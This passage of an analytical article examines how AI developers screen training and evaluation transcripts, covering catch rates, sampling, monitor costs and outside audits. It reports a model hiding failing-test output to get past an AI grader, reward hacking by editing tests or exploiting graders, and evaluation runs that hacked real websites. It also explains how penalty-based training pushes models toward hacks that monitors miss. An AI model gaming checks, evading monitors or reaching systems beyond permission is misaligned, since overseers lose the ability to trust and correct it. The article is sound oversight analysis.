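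| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's internal teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The triage was efficient because the model cut 133 million exchanges down to a number that a few people could read in days, and staff focused most of their effort on the 62 transcripts that had no obvious explanation.

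The result is strongest for those 62, because staff read all of them, and weaker for the red-teaming group. If none of the 30 sampled transcripts showed misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 still could have, at 95% confidence. The "red-teaming" label doesn't rule out misuse either. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a person planning an attack could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors, and The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have looked like part of an exercise.

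The largest uncertainty is about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag. The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone reading any of them, and it gives no catch rate for the screen. Sonnet 5 read the human side of the conversations. If it didn't see the model's replies, it could have passed a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous answer.

A random sample would have been a poor way to close this gap. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 100 dangerous exchanges remained among the 133 million, staff would have had to read roughly four million exchanges and find no dangerous ones. At a minute each, that would have taken about 67,000 hours. A small random sample could still have revealed a large failure, such as a whole category of question that the screen missed.

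The red-teaming exercises offer an easier way to test the screen, because red-teamers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Suppose all 378 flags in this group were correct. The catch rate would be about 95% if 400 red-teaming conversations deserved a flag, but 19% if 2,000 did. That total is therefore one of the most useful missing figures. However, a real attacker might ask subtler questions than a red-teamer.

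Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument doesn't depend on the screen's catch rate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous but argues that one exchange could matter a great deal to someone stuck on a single step.

### Activity that no screen covered

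Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous conversations, but the system had missed all of them for eleven months because they never reached any review. If problems are equally common across a company's activity, a screen that catches 95% of problems in the activity it covers, but covers only 60% of that activity, catches 57% of all problems. Tests of the screen itself would still show a 95% catch rate. Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

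Anthropic reported in July 2026 that unauthorized access to real computer systems had occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations test a model rather than train it, but finding the incidents posed the same problem of reading huge numbers of transcripts. The first incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, that summarizes Anthropic's answers to earlier questions. OpenAI made a similar failure public on July 21, and Anthropic began going through its own evaluation transcripts two days later.

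The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would expose a badly misaligned model, and says 141,006 evaluation runs had unintended internet access. Three of those runs involved hacking real websites.

At that rate, about one run in 47,000, a random sample would have been almost useless, because reading 1,000 runs would have given only a 2% chance of seeing one of the three. An automated search of every transcript was the practical way to find them, and the retrospective review did find them. The delay therefore came at least partly from not looking, which makes it weaker evidence of how well a model can recognize a hack when it reads one. Anthropic can't be sure these three were the only ones without knowing how many such incidents its search would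 miss.

In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It has also extended its automated monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

Screening more training episodes takes more computing power. In 2026, OpenAI widened its monitoring of training with a system that escalates concerning cases to staff, and reported that the system used about 20% as much compute as the process it monitors. If screening every episode takes 20%, screening 15% of them with the same compute per episode would take only 3%, which helps explain why a developer might screen only a sample.

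The compute figure shows that OpenAI puts substantial effort into monitoring, but it is little evidence of how many problems the monitor misses. A monitor could use that much compute and still miss half of the reward hacks. To judge it, an outsider would need to know what share of planted hacks it catches, how many cases it sends to staff and what audits find in the cases it clears. Comparable figures from other companies seem scarce. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything similar to Anthropic's disclosures about failures in its own safeguards.

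### Why developers avoid rewarding a model for passing the screen

A developer with a good screen could use it in training by lowering the reward for any episode it flags. But the model could then avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the screen doesn't detect, and reinforcement learning favors whichever earns more reward.

Take a difficult programming task that the model solves honestly half the time. A passing result earns 1 point, and a flag costs 1 point. The model can also cheat by editing the tests, which the screen notices 95% of the time, or by exploiting a bug in the grader, which it notices 20% of the time. Both tricks always produce a passing result. Ignoring false alarms, the average rewards are:

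| Behavior | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Editing the tests | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Exploiting the grader | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With the penalty, editing the tests earns less reward than honest work, but exploiting the grader still earns more. Training would therefore push the model toward exploiting the grader, which the screen usually misses. If the two hacks were equally common at first, the screen's overall catch rate would fall from 57.5% to 20% as grader exploits replaced test edits.

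In this example, exploiting the grader would score lower on average than honest work if the penalty were raised above 2.5 points per flag. But no penalty affects a hack that the screen never flags, and heavy penalties make false alarms more damaging, because the model also learns to avoid harmless behavior that looks suspicious.

The developer also can no longer use the screen to measure progress. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes contain hacks and the screen flags 80 of them. After training with the penalty, it flags eight. This could mean that only ten hacks remain and the screen still catches 80% of them, or that there are still 100 and the screen catches only 8% because the model has learned to hide them. In the second case, staff who read the flagged episodes would think the model rarely cheats, and they would have fewer episodes to read when they needed to read more.

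An episode from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Opus 4.8 shows how a model can evade a screen. An AI grader checked whether the model had finished its work. The grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and kept sending the model back because it found signs of failing tests. The model read the grader's script and decided that the grader was wrong, so it deliberately stopped writing the word "failed" and produced clean test output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. This was a single instance outside training, and it doesn't show that training against a monitor had taught the model to do this. But if a training environment had rewarded the trick, the model would have learned to use it more often.

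The safer response to a flag is to fix what caused the behavior. A developer can repair the faulty environment, correct the grader or return to an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training. Staff then use the screen to decide where to look, not to set the reward for each episode. In summer 2026, Anthropic built a new classifier for high-risk training environments and modified it so that training wouldn't push the model to evade it.

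This reduces the pressure on the screen but doesn't remove it. If a developer keeps changing its training until the screen stops flagging cases, it may select a version of the model whose problems the screen misses. thezvi has a similar worry about alignment tests, since a company that knows what it will measure is "likely to manage it". Such selection is much weaker than a penalty on every episode, because the developer chooses among a few versions of the model while reinforcement learning acts on millions of episodes. The developer could keep one screen or set of audits entirely out of these decisions for comparison.

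### When private reasoning affects the reward

The same problem arises with the private reasoning that models write before they answer. Much of what Anthropic's reviews found appeared only in that reasoning, such as the guess behind the cube puzzle. If reasoning counts toward the reward, a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes it less useful as evidence.

Anthropic tries to keep reasoning out of the reward calculation, but it has repeatedly failed to do so completely. thezvi quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes in which the reasoning leaked into the calculation:

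| Model | Episodes affected |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These may be underestimates. Anthropic says it had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. According to thezvi, the company thinks the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning, as suggested by results on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model then did.

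The percentages don't show how much each leak changed the model. A grader that sees the reasoning but scores only whether the code works may hardly respond to it, while one that scores the overall impression could respond strongly. To estimate the effect, an outsider would need to know what the affected graders rewarded. The effect also matters for the training reviews, because a screen that reads reasoning could catch a smaller share of problems in a model whose reasoning was heavily exposed to graders than in one with little exposure. A catch rate measured on one model then wouldn't apply to the other.

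### Who checks the screening

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check these systems directly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during that process. A review of this kind can find weak arguments, but not a bad training episode that the company's own screen overlooked.

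Anthropic also uses its models to check its public reports. For the Opus 5 card, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but identified two main shortfalls. The draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, and it understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response. This is a useful check on whether the company reports what it knows, but it can't draw on internal discussions for problems that no person or tool has noticed.

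To estimate how many problems the screen misses, an outside evaluator would need access to unflagged training transcripts, the power to choose a random sample and enough expert time to read it. A first audit could be fairly small. If evaluators read 300 random episodes that the screen had passed and found no serious problems, they could say with 95% confidence that such problems affected no more than 1% of passed episodes. That wouldn't rule out rare hacks, but it would test the screen without relying on the developer's own models to decide what people see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. It didn't request one for the August report, according to The Next Web.
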